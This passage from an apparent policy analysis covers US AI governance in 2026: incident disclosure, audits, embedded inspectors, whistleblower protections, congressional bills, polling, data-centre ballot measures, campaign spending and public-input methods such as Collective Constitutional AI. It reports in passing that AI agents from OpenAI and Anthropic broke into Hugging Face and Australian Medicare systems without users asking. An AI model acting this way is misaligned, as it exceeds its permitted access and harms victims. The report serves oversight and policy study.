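Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some of this information secret. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, forbids the state to publish anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. A public account of how an agent got into a network could also help criminals do the same. These are good reasons to write a full report for officials and a shorter one for everyone else. Drug companies already give the FDA much confidential data on similar terms. Secrecy does more harm when it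 stops officials from sharing information with each other. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict sharing assessments of internal use, even though the federal government would have to deal with any threat to national security.

### Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

An independent audit could partly answer the complaint about paperwork, because someone other than the developer would check whether its staff follow its plan. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dropped the audits when he wrote SB 53. Illinois has since included independent audits in its own frontier AI law, SB 315. California's approach is a registry of auditors, which should make it easier to find out who does this work, but SB 53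 does not require developers to hire one.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill probably would have required a report, since its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this increased the risk of serious harm. Its annual audits might have helped less, since they would have caught the activity between May and July only by luck. But they could have revealed earlier that one team's discoveries did not reach another, or that nobody was searching old training runs for intrusions. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that it began only after the Hugging Face attack.

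OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate that attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their findings alongside the company's own. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could explain the agents' behaviour in detail, but they couldn't determine whether managers had ignored warnings, which is what a regulator would most want to know. State attorneys general are better placed to find out. Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena, which a company can't narrow as it likes, and California's has opened an investigation.

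An auditor who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to go easy on it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by creating a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors could work under similar rules, and a regulator could choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer. It would be harder to stop people moving between developers and the bodies that oversee them, because so few people understand frontier models. Of the people who worked on Ziosi's report about California's law, one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

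An evaluator who works inside a company can watch events as they happen. METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was a step in this direction, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. No American law requires a developer to admit such an evaluator, give them any particular document, or let them warn the government. The nuclear industry has a stronger version of this arrangement, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s.

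An inspector of that kind at OpenAI could have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was continuing. In August, the same inspector could have told Australia about Medicare without waiting for the company to gather more facts. This channel would probably have made more difference to both incidents than any other, but it also carries the greatest risk of leaks. Inspectors who spend years at one company may also come to share its staff's views. The nuclear regulator moves its inspectors between plants to prevent this, which would be harder with only a handful of leading AI developers.

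### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before any inspector does. California's SB 53 requires developers to give staff an internal way to raise concerns. It also bans retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical risks and disclose a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. These employees can sue if the company punishes them. Disclosure is voluntary, so the law sets no deadline for it.

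This protection would have had limited use in the summer of 2026. The people who saw the odd behaviour in May might not have thought it catastrophic, and an employee who misjudged the danger would have risked losing the law's protection. The Medicare breach was less dangerous still, and the obvious people to warn were officials in Canberra, whom the law does not mention. A broader law could protect good-faith reports of any serious security failure, including reports to the government of an affected country. Developers would worry about staff passing trade secrets to foreign officials, but the law could name the offices allowed to receive such reports.

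Staff also have to know that they are free to talk. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

### Congress and its lost experts

Members of Congress mostly asked the companies for information by letter. On 10 August, 23 House members wrote to Amodei that Anthropic had not released the logs of its own agents' break-ins, and a similar letter went to Altman. Neither man had replied publicly when MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* appeared. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that in September a bipartisan group of ten members warned House leaders against relying on "self-selected public reporting of incidents".

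In an October letter, House Democrats asked for notice of incidents within 48 hours. Nobody appears to have reported a reply from the companies. The deadline is practical, because OpenAI had just met it in Australia. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Had OpenAI followed the same rule in August, Australia would have known about the Medicare incident four weeks earlier. In the Hugging Face case, a 48-hour deadline starting when OpenAI made the connection would have changed nothing, because OpenAI went public within a day. Neither the letter nor the voluntary White House accord carries a penalty.

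A binding rule may follow, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, outlines one. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill in November to widen incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats also plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and a committee they control can issue subpoenas.

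Congress would still need people who can understand the answers. It once employed such people at the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency it created in 1972 to advise members of both parties on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office and chose its studies. The office could contradict the executive branch with some authority. In 1988, for example, it warned that President Reagan's planned missile shield might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, because nobody could fully test the software beforehand. The office cost about $20 million a year and produced some 750 reports. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut spending, stopped funding it.

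Developers had no general duty to report incidents to the office, so an identical office in 2026 would not have discovered either break-in. But its staff could have read OpenAI's August report and told members what to ask next, starting with why the outside investigation covered only 18 days. Without such staff, members have to rely on whoever offers to explain the technology, and many of those people work for the developers or want to. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new House group, plans to assess incidents by consulting its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. That may be quick, but Congress would be relying partly on the industry to explain the industry's own failures.

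The old office would be too slow for AI if it were revived unchanged. Its studies often took more than a year, and at the recent pace AI time horizons grow about eightfold in a year. A new version would need to brief members within days of an incident as well as write long studies, and would need a legal right to see the reports developers now send to state agencies.

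## How public opinion becomes law, and what blocks it

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few name AI as the issue they care about most. A politician can ignore a popular demand at little risk if nobody bases their vote on it, so polls on AI are useful only if they measure how much people care as well as what they want.

### What people want and how much they care

In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Four in five chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This result is more informative than most polls on AI because the question included a drawback of the rules. Later polls also found support for regulation. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for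 the government to pursue AI regulation, and National Law Review cites an October 2026 survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation.

The United States, whose laws matter most to frontier developers, has one of the publics most worried about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in early 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median across the countries was 34%, and in South Korea the figure was 16%.

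Polls that ask about priorities are less consistent. The exit-poll figures below come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and the October figure comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | How fast AI has been developing | 64% "too fast" |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
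| NBC exit poll, 3 November | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% a "major" factor |
| NBC exit poll, 3 November | A new data centre in their community | 76% would oppose it |

Only 3% of voters put data centres first, while 56% called them important, and both figures can be right. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, points out that voters mainly fear higher electricity prices, and that a plurality in the October poll put the cost of living first. Someone worried about bills could put the cost of living first and still call data centres important. The exit poll probably overstates the issue's weight, because people asked about a topic in the news tend to agree that it matters. It also asked about AI and data centres together, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of superintelligence and how many of a nearby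 data centre. Other polls suggest that opposition was broad but was not most people's main concern. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

Campaigners commissioned some of the most striking polls. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll released by the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. Demand Progress, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters in late 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*,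 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, so the true figures may be lower, though independent polls leave little doubt about the direction of opinion.

The public agrees much less about who should write the rules. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry. That is awkward for Congress, which would have to give the work to a federal agency or leave much of it to the companies and their auditors.

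### The votes on data centres

In November 2026 some Americans voted directly on data centres, one part of AI development. The side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of certain developments.

The 40 results were less drastic than some reports suggested. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) states that voters banned data centres or halted planned ones in all 40 votes. By Bonatesta's count, voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Seventeen of the 27 were full or partial bans, and three were six-month moratoriums in Maine. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a vote on any development that exceeds set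 limits on land, power or water, such as 20 megawatts of electricity. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding.

Many of the limits also leave room for developers. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that the most common limit in the Midwest was a cap on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts, and that state law often protects projects already approved. A 25-megawatt cap would keep out the huge sites that train frontier models, but a company can build elsewhere. The votes therefore affect where AI infrastructure goes more than how fast AI develops. Construction would slow if enough towns and states refused it, but Harwood's voters have already shown that some places will not refuse.

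Still, these votes come closer to authorisation than anything else in American AI policy. Capital B reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so residents did not have to wait for a politician to ask them. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if that is an exaggeration, the side that spent more plainly lost. But none of the measures regulated the models themselves, whereas the Cambridge ordinance of 1977 set conditions on experiments inside the laboratory. A town can regulate land use, but Congress is the obvious body to regulate frontier models, and the United States has no national referendum.

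### Why the landslide is weak evidence of a mandate

Voters could influence federal AI policy only by choosing a member of Congress. Democrats won 260 House seats, their most in more than 30 years (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Citing the NBC exit poll, Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy in particular. But the voters were also angry about prices, the war with Iran and corruption, and each had only one House vote to express all of it.

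An election can even produce a winner with whom most voters disagree on every issue. This is called the Ostrogorski paradox, after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski. Suppose that five people vote for whichever party they prefer on more of three issues:

| Voter | Prefers on prices | Prefers on the war | Prefers on AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party A | Party B | Party B | Party B |
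| 2 | Party B | Party A | Party B | Party B |
| 3 | Party B | Party B | Party A | Party B |
| 4 | Party A | Party A | Party A | Party A |
| 5 | Party A | Party A | Party A | Party A |

Party B wins by three votes to two, although on each issue, including AI, three of the five voters prefer Party A. The polls suggest that no such reversal happened in 2026, but a count of seats could not have ruled one out, and the size of the Democratic majority adds no evidence about voters' views on AI beyond the polls and ballot measures.

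The result is even harder to interpret because both parties moved towards restricting data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, once wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but later said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests that Republicans' position had become too similar for the issue to help Democrats. Another explanation may be that candidates in difficult races were more likely to campaign on the issue.

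In late November, Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, warned that voters would be furious if Congress did nothing about affordability, healthcare and immigration, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. He did not mention AI in that warning. The party's plan for its first 100 days includes votes on Medicaid and health-insurance tax credits, and AI bills will have to compete with those for time.

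### The votes needed to pass a law

A bill becomes law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills with a filibuster, which means refusing to end debate. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. President Trump, who holds office until January 2029, has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*.

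CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports 56 Senate seats for the Democrats. The arithmetic below assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
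| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

As things stand, Democrats need about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators to override a veto. Two House seats in Louisiana go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favourites in both. If Democrats won both, they would need 28 House Republicans.

Finding four Republican senators looks feasible, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley already sponsor AI bills. Democrats could also abolish the filibuster by a simple majority vote, or use a budget bill, which cannot be filibustered. But Senate rules largely confine budget bills to taxes and spending, so an audit requirement would probably not qualify. The president could still veto a bill passed by either method.

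Congress can make AI rules harder to veto by putting them into a bill that the president needs, usually the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House now support adding limits on exports of AI chips to this year's defence bill. Negotiators may still drop a popular addition to get the main bill passed.

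A committee normally has to take up a bill before any of these votes, and Democrats themselves are part of the obstacle at this stage. Jeffries had declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Democrats also disagree about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks or make them easier to sue, according to National Law Review.

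Congress moves faster when both parties want something, as a bill on electricity shows. On 9 November, six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would change federal permitting and direct regulators to protect households from the costs of supplying data centres. The vote was only procedural, but 73 votes would be enough to override a veto in the Senate. No bill on the safety of frontier models has had that much support.

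### What the main bills would compel

The leading proposals differ in who would have to act and when. The law firm Crowell & Moring and the National Law Review describe them.

| Proposal | What it would compel | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers would have to assess safety continually, undergo independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". | House bill, under revision |
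| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Developers would have to meet federal safety standards, undergo independent audits before release and promptly report incidents, including loss of control over an agent. | Six principles, without a bill |
| CLAIM Act | Developers would have to pay for harm that their AI caused by conduct that would be unlawful for a person. | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. | House proposal |
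| Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's agency | A body modelled on the FDA would evaluate frontier models before release. | Campaign proposal |

Requiring approval before release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in the break-ins of summer 2026, because that model was never meant for release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers models that a company uses only internally, but the attack probably did not present an imminent catastrophic risk, so the commerce secretary could not have used it. The power also does not require the secretary to issue an order, and the secretary serves under a president who opposes binding rules. The bill's reporting duty would have been more certain to have an effect, provided that its definition of an incident was broader than California's.

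Under the CLAIM Act draft, Hugging Face would have had a strong claim against OpenAI. American law against hacking generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company whose agent did something nobody there asked for. The draft avoids this difficulty by using a different test, which is whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. A developer could reasonably object that it would be liable for behaviour it had taken every sensible step to prevent. The usual answer is that the developer is better placed than the victim to prevent the harm or insure against it.

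A public body could refuse a release only if developers needed its approval, and several proposals come close to requiring that. The Business Times describes a plan by Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim for a safety board with access to models before release, but access alone would not let the board block a release. Cantwell's audits would amount to approval only if the final text barred developers from releasing models that failed them. Senator Bernie Sanders and several House members would go further and pause advanced AI development.

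A stronger bill may be harder to pass. The FRONTIER Act was introduced by a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is now strengthening it. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and she may go ahead without him. That would not hurt the bill's chances in the House, where Democrats have votes to spare, but she would lose a valuable ally in persuading Republican senators or Trump.

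### Federal preemption of state laws

While Congress has debated, the states have passed most of America's AI laws. A federal law could override these state laws, which is called preemption, so it could remove rules as well as create them. A federal floor overrides only weaker state laws and lets states add stricter ones, while a federal ceiling overrides the stricter laws too.

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 to 1. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become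 US midterm battleground* explains that the White House therefore also urged Congress to override state laws it called overly burdensome.

The elections made a broad federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter AI rules, unlikely. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum, and that Cantwell, who is positioned to chair the Senate committee leading on AI, has opposed overriding state laws. In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to prohibit preemption of state laws. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only less stringent state laws. But AP reported in December that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption, and a ceiling could return in exchange for Republican votes. Whether that would be a good trade depends on how strong the federal standard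 is. A national law as strong as Illinois's, which requires audits, would protect more people than a few state laws do, but a weak one would leave everyone with less protection than Illinois residents have now.

Public opinion can become law more easily in the states, which don't have to wait for Congress. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. A governor can still veto a bill, as Gavin Newsom did with California's first attempt at compulsory audits, and a state can do little about national security or an incident abroad.

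### The voluntary alternative

The Trump administration prefers to ask for cooperation, as in its June 2026 order on voluntary early access to models and the White House accord of September. The heads of the main frontier developers signed the accord, along with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of future regulation, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing".

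Companies can act on voluntary promises at once, whereas even a popular bill would take months. These promises may also have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers. But the commission would have to choose to bring the case, and a victim of a rogue agent could not sue under the accord. Voters also have little control, since a company can withdraw or reinterpret its promise without asking anyone. The Business Times article, an opinion piece by a former Unesco official, proposes turning both the June provisions and the September commitments into legal duties. Companies that intend to keep their promises would lose little. Their main legitimate worry would be that vague wording becomes risky once there are penalties.

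### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded largely by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light national rules, while Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives both groups' results shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

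| Group | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |

The percentages are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future mostly lost when it took risks. It and a linked committee spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who also lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

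Both groups put much of their money into primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost that primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, according to NDTV Profit, so the side with less AI money won. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes him as buried by Big Tech's money. The spending against him may have hurt him, but it does not explain the result by itself.

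Campaign money can also frighten politicians who are not its targets. The head of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, told Wired that Leading the Future had sought to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Election results would not show whether this worked, because the effect would be that some bills were never introduced. It did not work on everyone. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's support.

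Larger sums came from individuals and other industries. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent more than $445 million, including $205 million on a failed attempt to win a Texas Senate seat for Ken Paxton, according to federal filings cited in The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Musk has many interests besides AI, so not all of this should be counted as AI money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called, and spent $74.7 million on the losing side. That wasn't all AI money either, since most of it probably went to the crypto industry's $64 million campaign against Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

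### Lobbying, expertise and threats to leave

Companies whose preferred candidates lose can still lobby the winners. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent $24.4 million on lobbying in 2024, and that OpenAI spent $1.76 million, almost seven times as much as in 2023. Companies have to report how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not what they ask for, so it is hard to judge their influence from the filings.

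Nvidia's case shows how much access to the president can achieve without a vote in Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, grew close to Trump and lobbied for months to sell H200 chips to China. The administration agreed in December 2025. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips made by Nvidia and its rival AMD to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. With Democrats about to take over Congress, the company has been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

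Lawmakers also depend on the companies' expertise, and several of the main proposals would leave the technical content to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that consults industry. This is reasonable, but it moves many important decisions to meetings that few voters will hear about. WilmerHale, which advises companies, suggests they engage early to help shape "workable requirements". Public funding for independent experts to attend the same meetings would help balance the advice.

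A company can also warn that it will leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 the company argued that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Such warnings are not very convincing, because laws like these apply to any company that does business in a place, wherever its headquarters are. To escape SB 1047, a developer would have to give up its Californian customers. A warning that a company will put its data centres elsewhere is more credible, because a customer in Ohio can use a model that runs in another state.

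### The companies' case for national rules

Leading the Future's argument for a single national framework is reasonable. From January 2027, the same incident could be reportable within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, perhaps under different definitions once other states pass their own laws. A large developer can afford lawyers to handle these differences, but a start-up that sells hiring software in 20 states may not be able to. State laws on hiring and chatbots also vary much more than those on frontier models, where New York and Illinois largely copied California. And because a model is the same product in every state, the strictest large state can end up setting rules for people who never voted for its legislature.

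This is a good argument for a federal law, but a poor one for overriding state laws before one has replaced them. It also doesn't settle how strict the national rules should be. A company that wanted only uniformity would accept strict national rules, but AP notes that it remains unclear how much oversight the companies would tolerate.

Competition with China is the industry's other main argument. As Biometric Update summarises it, a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies while China races ahead. Nvidia weakened this argument by lobbying to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies. The concern is still serious, because if Chinese developers took the lead, American voters would have even less control over the most capable models than they have now. But its force depends on how much a rule would slow development. It is a strong argument against a unilateral halt, but hardly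 an argument at all against requiring developers to report a break-in within 48 hours. Approval before release falls somewhere in between, because a slow agency could cost a developer months of sales. But China's regulator already reviews models before the public can use them, mainly for political content, so American developers would not be the only ones waiting for approval.

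## Citizens' assemblies and public input into AI companies' rules

In a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen by lottery studies a single subject, hears from experts, debates and writes recommendations. Members can give more detailed answers than voters in an election, who must respond to many questions with one vote. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums have met worldwide. AI developers have used parts of this method to ask the public how their models should behave.

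### From the lottery to the report

An assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses for the lottery, and the organisers sent each one a questionnaire and an invitation. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to give up two weekends, and the organisers chose 40 of them.

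The organizers used a weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political views, adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would come close to all the targets, and then drew names at random.

| Share of group | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-wing (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

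The weighting removed the surplus of graduates among the volunteers, but people on the right were still slightly underrepresented. Weighting also cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and the members tended to be regular voters, so the assembly probably overrepresented people who enjoy politics.

The members spent most of the first day and a half hearing from experts, questioning them, and meeting two members of parliament. They then sorted their concerns into eight clusters, cut these to five on the third day, and wrote proposals on the fourth. They voted where they disagreed, and watched on a large screen as the organisers edited the text. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

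Nobody had promised to act on any of this. The organisers call the proposals "a working basis" for academic and political reflection.

### Why an assembly can disagree with a poll

A poll records what people think now, including people who have hardly thought about the subject. In the Swiss survey, 53% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, and 27% did not know who should be mainly responsible for governing it. The assembly's members had four days to form a view, and they proposed specific institutions.

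On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before. Learning may explain the change, but so may the choice of speakers, since a professor from the AI centre gave the opening presentation and spoke again on the second day. The members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is only partly reassuring because people can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented to them. In the Taiwanese assembly on deepfake scams, by contrast, deliberation reduced support for a popular measure.

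An assembly is also a poor way to measure public opinion. If a country were split evenly on a question, a simple random sample of 40 people would still produce a majority of at least 60% for one side more than a quarter of the time. A government should therefore give more weight to an assembly's reasons than to its vote counts, and could hold a second assembly to see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

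### What Meta and OpenAI tried

The companies' best-known trials date from 2022 to 2024. Meta first ran a Community Forum on bullying in its virtual-reality platform, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the problem in small online groups. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI. More than 1,000 people took part in each, discussing topics such as how open chatbots should be with users and what data they should keep. In August 2026 Landemore called the forums one-off pilots and urged Meta to create a standing version, so Meta does not seem to have made them a regular practice.

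In 2023 OpenAI awarded $100,000 each to ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design methods for public input into AI rules, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The original call, *Democratic inputs to AI*, described the work as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* reports that many teams found that opinions changed from day to day, and that it was hard to reach people with little internet access or to find agreement between polarised groups.

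When the grants ended, OpenAI continued the work on a modest scale by forming a team called Collective Alignment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company then ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a further survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for how its models should behave. OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed.

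OpenAI's control over the process is a more serious weakness than the number of people consulted. The company wrote the rulebook, chose what to ask about it and decided which objections to accept, and surveying a million people would not change that. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, complains that it never came close to the scale OpenAI's reach could support, but a well-chosen sample of 1,000 is large enough to measure opinion to within about three percentage points.

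### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic went furthest, because it trained a model on rules that members of the public had written. It normally trains its models to follow a list of principles called a constitution. A model produces two possible answers to a prompt, a second model picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, replaced the company's list with a public one. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, set out the steps:

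1. **Recruitment.** A survey company found 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. All had read or talked about generative AI, because people without that background had written off-topic statements in pilots.
2. **Statements and votes.** Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. The organisers supplied 21 examples. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. In all they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
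3. **Moderation.** The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible to follow, which left 275.
4. **Selection.** The organisers ranked these by how well they did across groups with different opinions, and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. **Rewriting.** They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became an instruction to choose the most respectful response.
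6. **Training.** They trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions.

The selection step is a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Software divided the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

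The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group. If A were three times as large as B, a statement that 95% of A and 30% of B supported would have 79% support overall, but it would score less than 0.3 and fail. The rule therefore gives a small group something close to a veto. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds, because a statement with 90% support in each of five groups would score only 0.59.

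The rule protects minorities, but it also excludes the questions on which people disagree. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that one rejected statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. A model still has to answer prompts in which those values conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, although settling them is a major reason people need democracy.

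The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public one placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The resulting models were about equally capable:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
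| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

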